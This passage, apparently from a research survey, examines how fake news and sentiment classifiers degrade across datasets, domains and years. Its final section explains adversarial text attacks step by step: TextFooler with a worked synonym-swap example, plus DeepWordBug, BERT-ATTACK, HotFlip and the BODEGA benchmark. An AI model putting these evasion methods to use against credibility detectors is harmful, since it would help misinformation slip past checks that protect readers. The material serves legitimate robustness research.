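Testing a detector on another dataset changes many things at once, including what the labels mean. Verhoeven and colleagues cite Hoy and Koulouri (2022), who found that models did worse on similar but unseen datasets even when the period or topic stayed the same. They also cite Kochkina and colleagues (2023), who found that scores within one dataset greatly overestimate scores on others.

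In a recent study, Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on each of four datasets and tested it on three. One of these, which they call Kaggle, contains about 26,000 articles from a competition on that site and is separate from ISOT. The table shows macro-F1, with a small zero-shot Llama 3.1 model for comparison.

| Training data | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
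| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| None (Llama 3.1) | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.851 |

The detector trained on ISOT had an accuracy of 54.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.354 on the Kaggle articles, exactly what a program would score by giving every article the same label. Its accuracy on FakeNewsNet was 28.5%, which means that it flagged most of the real articles as fake, as one would expect from a detector that labels anything unlike Reuters articles as fake.

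Training on NELA worked far better, and on the Kaggle articles it beat training on Kaggle. NELA's labels are crude, but it has hundreds of thousands of articles from many outlets. The NELA-trained detector's score of 0.961 on ISOT is harder to interpret, because NELA probably includes Reuters articles and the detector may have recognised their style.

Kishi and colleagues also added NELA to each of the smaller datasets, which raised F1 on unfamiliar datasets by 27 points on average. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from NELA, because including the smaller, carefully labelled datasets did not improve the average on other datasets. Detectors trained on a smaller dataset plus NELA averaged 0.733, while the one trained on NELA alone averaged 0.744 over the same comparisons.

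### Training a detector to rely less on names

Detectors do worse over time partly because the names of people and places become more or less associated with fake news. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in a dataset of posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Of the posts mentioning Donald Trump, 3% were fake from 2010 to 2017, compared with 67% in 2018. The first figure is based on 29 posts, but names with more data also changed. For Nanjing, the share of fake posts fell from 69% of 158 to 8% of 51. A detector that had learned to treat the city's name as a sign of fake news would have done badly on the 2018 posts that mentioned it.

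Their remedy, ENDEF (short for entity debiasing framework), adds a second network during training and discards it afterwards:

1. A language tool picks out the entities in each item, such as people, places and companies.
2. The second network sees only this list and produces a score, r_E, for how likely the item is to be fake.
3. An ordinary detector sees the whole text and produces its own score, r_P.
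4. A weighted sum of the two becomes the training prediction, ŷ = σ(α·r_P + (1 − α)·r_E), where α sets the balance and the function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training reduces the error of ŷ and, with a weight of 0.2, the error of the entity network on its own.
5. Once training is over, the prediction is σ(r_P) alone.

The entity network learns what names predict so that the detector doesn't have to. With the standard loss, each training item changes r_P in proportion to y − ŷ, where y is 1 for fake and 0 for real. Suppose the entity network has learned that items about Trump are real and has brought ŷ down to 0.03. Another real item about him then changes r_P by only 0.03 units, while a fake one changes it by 0.97. The detector therefore learns mostly from items where the name misleads.

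Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. Macro-F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop. BERT's score on Weibo rose from 0.760 to 0.771. On data from a working online system, the relative improvement was 0.6% to 2.6%.

These gains are consistent but small. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which splitting the data by date instead of randomly lowered the performance of existing methods by about 10%, so most of the loss probably remains. Names are only one thing that changes, and they are still in the text the detector receives. ENDEF also deletes or masks random words and entities during training, which may explain part of the improvement.

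MDFEND trains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much weight each gets for a given domain. Zhu and colleagues used the year of publication as the domain, and on Weibo MDFEND scored 0.705 without ENDEF, below plain BERT. In 2023, Hu and colleagues proposed FTT (forecasting temporal trends), which groups past news into topics, forecasts how common each will be in the coming months, and gives more weight in training to those forecast to grow.

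### Emerging topics and large language models

Fake news about the pandemic looks much harder to detect in work on social media posts. *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on general Twitter posts and tested them on posts about COVID-19. RoBERTa, using only the text, was right 47.9% of the time. The paper's own system, CSDA, was right 71.3% of the time. CSDA also uses the replies to each post, and tries to separate the parts of the discussion that indicate falsehood on any subject from those specific to one subject.

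Much of that improvement may be possible without the replies. A version of RoBERTa reached 70.3% using invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours features whose link to the label is the same across parts of the training data. The one-point difference is well within the variation between random seeds. Adding 80 labelled COVID-19 posts to CSDA's training helped more, bringing it to 77.2%.

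The same event did not lower performance in misinfo-general, where the outlets and their labels stayed the same, so an outlet's writing style still predicted the right label. In the Twitter experiment, the period and dataset changed along with the event, since separate teams had collected the two sets of posts years apart. Each post also had its own label instead of one based on its outlet's reputation. Gong and colleagues' main results don't include scores on posts like those used in training, so one can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the shift.

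Large language models avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on one training set. In tests by Kishi and colleagues, the small Llama model did about as well as BERT trained on NELA, except on ISOT. Results on misinfo-general varied more, and Llama 3 with eight billion parameters had an MCC of only 0.25. On a sample of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better than the fine-tuned encoder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.46 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the encoder.

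The articles weren't really held out for these models, though, because the corpus ends in 2022 and both models are more recent. When Verhoeven and colleagues read the models' intermediate steps, they found frequent references to the reliability of an article's publisher and the people it quoted. That knowledge is useful in practice, but it won't help with a new outlet. A fair test would need articles published after the model's training data ends, preferably from outlets founded after that date.

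### Machine-written news

Articles that language models write or reword are another shift, which misinfo-general mostly does not cover because it stops at the end of 2022. This shift happens even when no one is rewriting fake articles to fool a detector. If a newspaper uses a language model to tidy its reports and a propaganda site uses the same model to write its own, their styles would become more similar, and a detector that relies on differences in style would have less to distinguish them by.

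There is little direct evidence on text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, built a benchmark of 16,000 news items, each a picture with a caption, and used generative models to vary the pictures, the captions or both. Their basic fake items pair a genuine caption with a photograph from a different story. F1 fell by an average of 14.8 points across six detectors, but this figure matches the results for the test in which only the pictures changed, so it doesn't measure the effect of machine-written text.

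Replacing the original photographs with machine-made variants cut the share of real items that GPT-4o-mini recognised as real from 75.6% to 35.7%, while the share of fake items it caught rose slightly, from 91.1% to 93.1%. It seems to have treated the artificial look, or the lack of a match online, as a sign of falsehood. Detectors of written news might make the same mistake as a growing number of honest outlets use language models, but these results can't show whether they will.

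### What noisy labels hide

Noisy labels make a drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose a random fifth of the articles are mislabeled. A detector that judges 95% of articles correctly would score only 77%, since it agrees with 80% of the labels where it is right and with 20% where it is wrong. If a shift cut its true accuracy to 75%, its score would fall to 65%, a drop of 12 points instead of the real 20.

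Errors in publisher labels are systematic, which makes them worse than random errors. Every accurate report from an unreliable outlet is wrongly labelled fake, so a detector that recognises the outlet's style is marked correct, while one that correctly classifies the report itself is marked wrong. A detector that is better at telling true reports from false ones can therefore score lower on such data, both before and after a shift.

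Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from a range of outlets and judged only 30 of them probably or almost certainly not credible when read on their own. All but four of the 30 came from questionable or conspiracy outlets, so publisher labels carry information about individual articles. But the sample also suggests that much of what unreliable outlets publish looks acceptable in isolation. The researchers assume that a shift which hurts a detector on publisher labels would also hurt it on article labels. This is plausible for a change of style, but the pandemic test shows why the assumption may fail. A detector could keep matching outlets to their reputations without being able to tell which claims about the virus were true.

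Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, used different published lists of fake and traditional sites to measure how much fake news circulated about the 2016 American presidential nominees. The amount varied significantly from list to list, though trends over time were moderately consistent. Comparisons between years may therefore be safer than any single score.

Misinfo-general also cannot show what happens when the correct label changes. It applies ratings from October 2024 to everything an outlet published from 2017 onwards, even though a few sites changed owners during that time. If an outlet was reliable in 2018 but had become a propaganda site by 2022, its early articles would still carry the later rating, and a detector that classified them as reliable would be marked wrong.

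## Sentiment classifiers tested on new domains and later years

A sentiment classifier trained on one kind of review can fail on another because some words are praise in one domain and criticism in the other. According to *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, Turney noticed that "unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but may be praise, or at least neutral, for a film's plot. Domains also use different words for praise and complaint. A classifier trained only on book reviews, where a good novel is "well-written", has had little chance to learn that "reliable" is praise for a radio.

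Some domains are also harder than others whatever the training data. Turney's scoring method used no labelled reviews, yet it did much better on cars than on films. Turney's explanation is that good parts usually add up to a good car, whereas a good film may contain unpleasant scenes, and describing them makes a review look negative. If a classifier trained on car reviews did badly on film reviews, only part of the drop would come from the change of domain. Researchers call that part the transfer loss and measure it by testing two classifiers of the same kind on the same reviews from the new domain. The loss is the accuracy of the classifier trained on the new domain minus the accuracy of the one trained on the old domain.

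### Linking domains through shared words

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced a dataset of Amazon reviews that became a standard test of transfer between domains. It covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive, 1,000 negative and between 6,000 and 35,000 unlabelled reviews for each. Training on one domain and testing on another gives 12 combinations.

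They also applied a remedy called structural correspondence learning, which needs unlabelled reviews from the new domain but no labels. It relies on pivots, words that are common in both domains and useful for judging sentiment, such as "excellent". Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose as pivots the words and two-word phrases that are frequent in both domains and most informative about the label in the old one.
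2. For each pivot, train a small classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot appears in it. This takes no human labelling, because the review itself contains the answer.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers in one matrix and compress it with singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising a large table by a few dimensions. Words that predict the same pivots end up with similar coordinates.
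4. Describe each review by these coordinates and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled reviews from the old domain.

"Well-written" and "reliable" both tend to appear alongside "excellent", so they get similar coordinates. The classifier then applies what it learns about "well-written" from book reviews to "reliable" in electronics reviews.

The method could mishandle words like "unpredictable" that are common in both domains but carry opposite sentiment in each. Its first step checks a word's link to sentiment only in the old domain, since the new one has no labels, so such a word could pass as a pivot and link the wrong words together.

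Ziser and Reichart replaced the separate classifiers with one neural network that predicts all the pivots at once. In a second version, they gave each pivot a fixed vector learned from other text, so that the network would treat "great" and "excellent" as nearly the same evidence. They reran the earlier methods themselves because previous papers had prepared and split the reviews differently, which made the published scores hard to compare.

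### What pretraining changed

Pretrained encoders reduced the need for such methods, since pretraining on billions of words already gives a model some information about what "reliable" means. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this helps when a classifier gets no training text from the new domain. One test paired SST's single sentences, written by professional critics, with IMDB's full-length reviews, written by ordinary viewers. The table shows accuracy. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes words in order, here using word vectors from word2vec.

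| Classifier | Trained and tested on SST | Trained on SST, tested on IMDB | Trained and tested on IMDB | Trained on IMDB, tested on SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues report how far a classifier's accuracy drops from its own test set to another dataset's, but this drop combines transfer loss with the difference in difficulty between the test sets. When the word-count classifier moved from IMDB to SST, its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. A word-count classifier trained on SST scored 80.6% on the same test set, so the transfer loss was 2.3 points. The rest of the drop arose because SST consists of single sentences, which give a word-count classifier less information. From SST to IMDB, the reported drop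 of about 7 points understates the transfer loss. The classifier trained on SST scored 12 points lower on the IMDB test set than the one trained on IMDB, which scored 85.9%.

Averaging the two directions cancels the difference in difficulty between the test sets, because each is used once in-domain and once out-of-domain. The average transfer loss was about 7 points for word counts, 18 for the LSTM, 4 for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa. These figures still include any effect of differences in the size and quality of the two training sets. The LSTM's result also shows that an in-domain score is a poor guide to robustness, since the LSTM trained on IMDB beat the word-count model by 4 points on IMDB but did almost 15 points worse than it on SST.

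A harder test set can even account for an entire drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues also divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine. A word-count classifier trained on reviews of American restaurants scored 87.2% on that cuisine and 82.4% on Chinese restaurants. The one trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants scored 82.2% on the same Chinese test, so those reviews were evidently harder to classify, and training on them gave no advantage. RoBERTa never lost more than 2.2 points between cuisines.

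Larger changes of subject still hurt performance. BERT's predictions of star ratings for Amazon reviews held up when it was trained and tested on different categories of clothing (men's, women's and baby), but were worse when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

The researchers could only partly explain why pretraining helped. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, was more robust, but the amount of text can't be the whole reason. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, yet BERT transferred much better. Larger versions of BERT also did not have smaller gaps than the basic one.

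A classifier that can't handle unfamiliar text might at least be less confident about it, so that a person could step in. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by giving SST classifiers texts such as newsgroup posts and picture captions. They set the confidence cut-off to flag 95% of these texts, then counted how many ordinary film reviews it also flagged. It flagged 88% of the reviews for a classifier using word counts, which makes the warning useless, and 31% for the large version of BERT. RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier after a change of domain, did worse than BERT on this test, at 43%. None of the unfamiliar texts were reviews, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier trained on film reviews would be less confident on reviews of kettles.

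### A benchmark built from the largest drops

Film reviews from two sources are a fairly mild shift. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier tests had made classifiers look too robust by choosing datasets for their popularity. They built a benchmark called BOSS, which covers sentiment and four other tasks, and chose its datasets by rule:

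- The training set should be large and varied. For sentiment they chose Amazon reviews from 29 product categories.
- The test sets should come from different sources, with at most one from each, and should differ in meaning from the training set. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two datasets' average text vectors.
- Among the remaining candidates, the researchers preferred whichever caused the largest drop in accuracy.

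To apply the third rule, they fine-tuned T5-large on the Amazon reviews, labeled positive, negative or neutral, and tested it on seven datasets. They kept the last three in the table.

| Test set | Kind of text | Average length in words | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews, none neutral | 130 | 86 | 95.6% |
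| IMDB | Film reviews, none neutral | 229 | 37 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 132 | 49 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 34 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 25 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Sentences, many written to fool a classifier | 14 | 57 | 47.4% |

Choosing test sets by the size of the drop in accuracy favours sets that are hard for everyone, so a drop from 91% to 47% or 50% may partly reflect the difficulty of the set rather than a failure to transfer. Similarity of meaning, a rough version of the distance between domains in theoretical error bounds, doesn't explain the pattern. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDB is, yet accuracy was 45 points lower on DynaSent. Length fits much better, since the three sets with low scores average 20 words or fewer and the others at least 55. A short text has fewer clues, and a model trained on longer reviews has seen fewer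 short texts.

The labels probably differ too. In Amazon and Yelp reviews, "neutral" presumably means a middling star rating, often from a reviewer who liked some things and disliked others. A neutral tweet may express no opinion at all. A classifier that has learned the first meaning would mislabel some tweets even if it handled their language perfectly. IMDB and DSC avoid the problem because they contain no neutral texts.

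Yuan and colleagues also varied the model's size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the share of the model's parameters that training could change. For sentiment, accuracy on the shifted sets rose roughly linearly with accuracy on Amazon, but by less than one point for each point gained on Amazon, so the gap between the two widened as classifiers improved.

Five training methods meant to improve robustness did little. FreeLB was the most successful across all the tasks. It makes small harmful changes to the word vectors during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It raised accuracy by 0.6 points on DynaSent and 1.5 on SST but lowered it by 2.0 on SemEval. Combining several models raised accuracy on SemEval from 49.9% to 55.0% but lowered it to 50.7% on Amazon itself.

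### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

The results changed far more when Yuan and colleagues ran several language models on the same test sets, prompting them with either instructions alone or a few labelled examples.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.6% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 74.1% |
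| LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, zero-shot | 75.7% | 54.1% | 37.6% | 46.4% |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 82.9% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 85.6% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Amazon examples | 87.8% | 77.2% | 65.3% | 75.1% |

The fine-tuned models scored highest on Amazon, and the two OpenAI models scored highest on the other datasets, by a wide margin on DynaSent and SemEval but by only 2 points on SST. The small LLaMA model did worse than the fine-tuned models on two of the three shifted datasets, so prompting did not guarantee robustness.

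These scores also help separate the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of the test set. None of the models reached 70% on SemEval, including those that were never fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 examples from SemEval's own training data, it scored 66.8%, slightly below its score with no examples. Hard or ambiguous tweets therefore probably account for a good part of the 41-point gap between Amazon and SemEval. GPT-3.5's 18-point lead over T5-large is only a rough guide to what a classifier might recover without training on tweets, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to Amazon reviews.

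The models' pretraining data may also have included the test texts, as in the tests of language models on misinfo-general. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the scores.

Later work on language models has not settled what counts as unfamiliar text. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists *BOSS* and DynaSent as benchmarks. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test sets are unfamiliar to the models. The testing service described in *aiXamine* (2025) uses 9,592 sentences made by restyling SST, for example by replacing "do" with "doth" or paraphrasing whole sentences. These sentences differ from ordinary film reviews, but their style may not be new to a language model, whose training data probably included plenty of Shakespeare.

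### Training on one year and testing on another

Later years provide a cleaner test than new domains if the source of the texts and the labelling method stay the same. *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) used two sentiment datasets that meet this condition fairly well. One has tweets from 2013 to 2020, labelled positive or negative according to their emojis. The other has one-star and five-star Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Each dataset has the same number of texts every year, half positive and half negative, so neither class proportions nor the amount of training data can cause a drop in performance.

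They trained a classifier on each year i and tested it on every year j. The temporal gap is G = j − i, which is positive when the test texts are newer than the training texts. The score for a gap is the average macro-F1 over all pairs of years with that gap:

P(G) = average of F(i, j) over all pairs with j − i = G.

With data from 2015 to 2018, P(2) averages two results, one from training on 2015 and testing on 2017, the other from training on 2016 and testing on 2018. N years of data give N − |G| pairs for a gap of G, so scores for the largest gaps are based on the fewest results. For the eight years of tweets, P(0) averages eight results and P(7) comes from a single pair.

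On tweets, scores fell slightly as the gap between training and test years grew, by similar amounts whether the test tweets were older or newer. On book reviews, classifiers did worse on older reviews but held steady on newer ones, sometimes scoring higher on them than on reviews from their own training year. Both declines were modest compared with those on a third dataset, of tweets for or against gender equality, where even the best model lost more than 10% on texts five years newer than its training data and more than 15% on texts five years older.

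Alkhalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary. About 60% of the distinct words in a year's tweets appeared in no other year, probably including many names, hashtags and misspellings. Book reviewers' vocabulary was more stable and shrank over time, so the early reviews used to train a classifier already contained most of the words in later ones.

Later book reviews may be easier to classify if they have a smaller vocabulary, and averaging by gap doesn't remove this effect. Every pair with a gap of +15 years tests on reviews from 2015 to 2018, and every pair with a gap of −15 tests on reviews from 2000 to 2003. Classifiers would then seem to lose no performance on newer reviews and a lot on older ones, even if the time gap had no effect. Comparing classifiers from different years on the same test year would separate the effect of the gap from the difficulty of the reviews,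 as with SST and IMDB.

The choice of model affected how high the scores were more than how fast they fell. The researchers compared six ways of representing words and six classification algorithms, and the curves had much the same shape for all the algorithms. Older word vectors, which give a word the same representation in every sentence, lost more performance on past data than models such as BERT, which use the surrounding words. RoBERTa was the best on both sentiment datasets. Classifiers that did best in the year of their training data generally stayed best in other years, so a developer with data from only one year can reasonably choose the classifier that does best on that year.

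A developer can also estimate the risk of decline without new labels. If U is the set of words in the training data and V the set in the test data, the familiarity score is

familiarity(U, V) = |U ∩ V| / |V − U|,

the number of test words that the training data contain divided by the number they don't. If 6,000 of 8,000 test words are familiar, the score is 6,000 / 2,000 = 3. Its correlation with classifier performance was 0.49 on the tweets and 0.58 on the book reviews. That accounts for only about a quarter and a third of the variation, so the score is a useful warning but a weak forecast.

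Counting words also misses changes in the associations of words that stay in use. Alkhalifa and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year's tweets and compared the vectors for the same phrase. For "@realDonaldTrump great", similarity to the first year's vector was 0.85 in 2014 and fell gradually to 0.52 in 2020. Emojis may drift in the same way. If people start using a cheerful emoji sarcastically, the labels in the tweet dataset become wrong, and a classifier that still judges the words correctly will score lower.

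### The LongEval contest and dates in the text

LongEval, a contest at the 2023 CLEF conference, turned this kind of test into a shared task. Entrants trained sentiment classifiers on dated posts, and the organisers tested them on one set from the same period and two from later periods, after a short and a long gap. Besides macro-F1, they reported the relative performance drop,

RPD = (f_later − f_same) / f_same,

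where f_same is the score on the same period and f_later the score on the later one. Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, trained a baseline that scored 0.7266 on the same period and 0.6725 after the short gap. Its RPD was (0.6725 − 0.7266) / 0.7266 = −0.074, a loss of 7.4%. After the long gap its score was 0.6595, a loss of 9.2%, so most of the decline came early.

Ninalga's contest entry came second overall, with a score of 0.6923, and had the smallest drop after the short gap, 6.6%. It put the year in front of every text, as in "year: 2023 text: I really do enjoy drinks with friends". The idea is that a model can learn that a phrase meant one thing in 2014 and another in 2020, instead of averaging the two. Training had three stages:

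1. A first model, the teacher, learns from the labelled posts with their true years.
2. The teacher labels a large number of unlabelled posts, each with its year replaced by a random one from 2013 to 2021.
3. A second model, the student, learns from the teacher's labels and then from the original labelled posts.

As evidence that the year matters, Ninalga gives the post "I really do enjoy being single", which the model scored 0.510 with the year 2018 and 0.495 with 2023. The cut-off is 0.5, so the label changed from positive to negative. But the score moved by only 0.015, and the labelled posts ended in 2021, so the model had no examples showing how the year 2023 should affect the score.

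The benefit in Ninalga's comparison was also small and uneven. After the short gap, the full method scored 0.683 and the baseline 0.673. After the long gap, the full method scored 0.672, below the 0.692 of a student that learned from the teacher's labels without random years or the final training on the original posts. The comparison includes no version clearly trained without dates, so it tests the random years more than the dates themselves.

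RPD slightly overstates the full method's advantage. The method lost 5.2% after the short gap, against 7.4% for the baseline, but it started from a lower score, 0.7210. Its loss would have been 6.0% if measured from the baseline's starting score, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from its lower score on same-period data.

The same conflict between stability and quality appeared in LongEval's other task, which tested search engines. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) report in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* that in both 2023 and 2024, the search systems whose results changed least over time were not the best. The 2025 contest covered only search, with one task on web pages and one on scientific papers.

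## Attack experiments that change words and characters

Unlike tests on new publishers, topics and years, attack experiments use texts altered to mislead the classifier. A program takes a text and searches for a small change that makes the classifier switch its label. The simplest attacks replace only a few words or characters.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, introduced by Jin and colleagues, is a black-box attack that needs the target model's output scores. It identifies the words that most affect the model's prediction, then replaces them with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes.

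To rank the words, the program deletes each one in turn. Let X be the text, Y the label that the victim gives it, X∖w the text without the word w, and F_Y the victim's confidence in Y. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is the drop in confidence:

I_w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the label to Z, the formula adds the rise in confidence in Z:

I_w = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

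With only two labels, confidence in Z rises by as much as confidence in Y falls, so the two brackets are equal. A word whose deletion flips the label therefore scores twice the drop in confidence in Y.

The program then works down the ranking, skipping function words such as "the". For each word it takes these steps:

1. Look up the nearest words in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together.
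2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the vector for the whole text moves too far.
4. Submit the surviving versions to the victim. If any of them flips the label, stop and return the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers confidence most and go on to the next word.

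Suppose a victim labels the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" as positive, with a confidence of 0.80. Deleting words gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.35 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| acting | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| thin | 0.91 | −0.11 |

The program starts with "wonderful" and uses word vectors to find the candidate replacements "marvellous", "wondrous", "wonder" and "strange". The part-of-speech filter removes the noun "wonder", and the similarity filter removes "strange". Confidence is 0.76 with "marvellous" and 0.57 with "wondrous". Neither flips the label, so the program keeps "wondrous" and moves on to "acting". Replacing it with "playing" lowers confidence to 0.46, and the label becomes negative. The review now reads "The plot is thin but the playing is wondrous", which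 is oddly worded but still positive.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT, which was one of the best classifiers available at the time, on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. They also attacked older networks, including an LSTM.

| | MR | IMDB | Yelp | Kaggle fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 90.9% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| BERT's accuracy after the attack | 11.5% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 19.3% |
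| Share of words changed | 16.7% | 6.1% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Queries per text | 166 | 1,134 | 827 | 4,403 |
| LSTM's accuracy after the attack | 3.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

These accuracies are far below the 50% or so that a classifier would get by guessing if it had learned nothing useful about a new domain, because an attack keeps changing a text until the classifier gets it wrong. The attacks changed about three words in an MR extract, 13 in an IMDB review and 100 in a news article.

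Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When the researchers changed the same share of words in MR extracts but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with ranking. Replacing words with synonyms did limited harm unless the attack targeted the few words on which a particular prediction depended.

The words an attacker must change differ between classifiers. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network, an older design. An attacker would therefore usually need access to the target classifier or a very similar one.

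Without the similarity filter, BERT's accuracy on MR fell a little further, to 6.2%, but the replacements were worse. In one extract about computer-animated faces, the program replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off. Even "affective" is a doubtful synonym, and human readers would have to judge how often such changes preserve the meaning.

### Why the news classifier was harder to attack

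BERT still classified 19.3% of news articles correctly after the attack, compared with 6.6% to 13.6% of reviews. With 1,000 texts per dataset, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was wider for the older networks, at about 13 points, so it probably has more to do with the data than with BERT.

Length is one possible cause, since an attack may have to change more of the evidence in a longer article. But IMDB reviews are ten times as long as MR extracts, and they were only slightly harder to attack when the target model was BERT and easier when it was the LSTM. The news articles are four times as long as the IMDB reviews, so length may still matter at that scale.

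The classifier is unlikely to have learned something about truth that stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms, because it cannot check facts and the attack turned 80% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Source cues seem to be the most likely explanation. Even the older networks scored 99.9% on the full Kaggle test set, similar to the near-perfect scores that house style made possible on ISOT. House style affects so many words that an attack has to change many of them, and names and formatting have few synonyms.

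Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse, although they give no figures for either direction. They call this intuitive, and it is what one would expect if the classifier recognised the style of mainstream news and called everything else fake. Awkward synonyms move a real article away from that style but can't easily give a fake article the style of a news agency. A propagandist would want fake articles to pass as real, so the drop from 97.8% to 19.3% probably overstates how useful this attack would be to them.

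### Other ways to search

In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) compared TextFooler with seven other attacks. Three of those seven use very different search methods.

**Character edits.** DeepWordBug replaces, removes, inserts or reorders characters in the most important words, so that "wonderful" might become "wonderfull". A reader hardly notices the change, but the classifier under attack may not recognise the word. BERT splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, and the pieces of a misspelt word may have little connection with its meaning.

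**Replacement by a masked language model.** BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest replacement words. BERT was pretrained to fill gaps in sentences, so its suggestions suit the context. TextFooler chooses words using vectors that ignore context, and it replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. But a word BERT suggests can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. For example, "dull" and "superb" both fit after "The ending is".

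**Population search.** TextFooler never goes back to a word it has already replaced, so an early choice can make later ones worse. Genetic keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most promising and discards the rest. This takes many queries and isn't always better. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, Genetic fooled an LSTM on 97.0% of reviews by changing 14.7% of the words, while TextFooler fooled it on 99.7% by changing 5.1%.

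**Gradient-guided edits** need white-box access, so the comparison left them out. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known example. It represents each position in the text as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the character that stands there. One calculation through the network then gives the gradient, which measures how quickly the victim's error L would rise if any of these numbers changed slightly. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at position i is

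∂L/∂x_ib − ∂L/∂x_ia,

so the attacker can compare every possible replacement without submitting each one. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a character is a large one. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, note that gradient attacks on text also tend to produce unnatural sentences that lose the original meaning.

### BODEGA

Earlier attack papers had used different datasets, victims and limits on how much the text could change, which made their results hard to compare. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA to test attacks under the same conditions. It covers four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack:

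| Task | What the victim reads | What counts as non-credible | Share non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A news article | The publisher is strongly partisan | 50% |
| Propaganda | A sentence from a news article | It contains one of 14 propaganda techniques | 29% |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 51% |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | The thread starts from a rumour | 33% |

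Hyperpartisan news detection is the task closest to ordinary fake news detection, and it has the same weakness because each article is given its publisher's label. In fact checking, unlike in the usual task, the attacked classifier receives evidence.

The four target models are a small LSTM trained from scratch, a fine-tuned BERT, and fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker sees the target model's confidence scores, knows its general design and training data, and can send unlimited queries.

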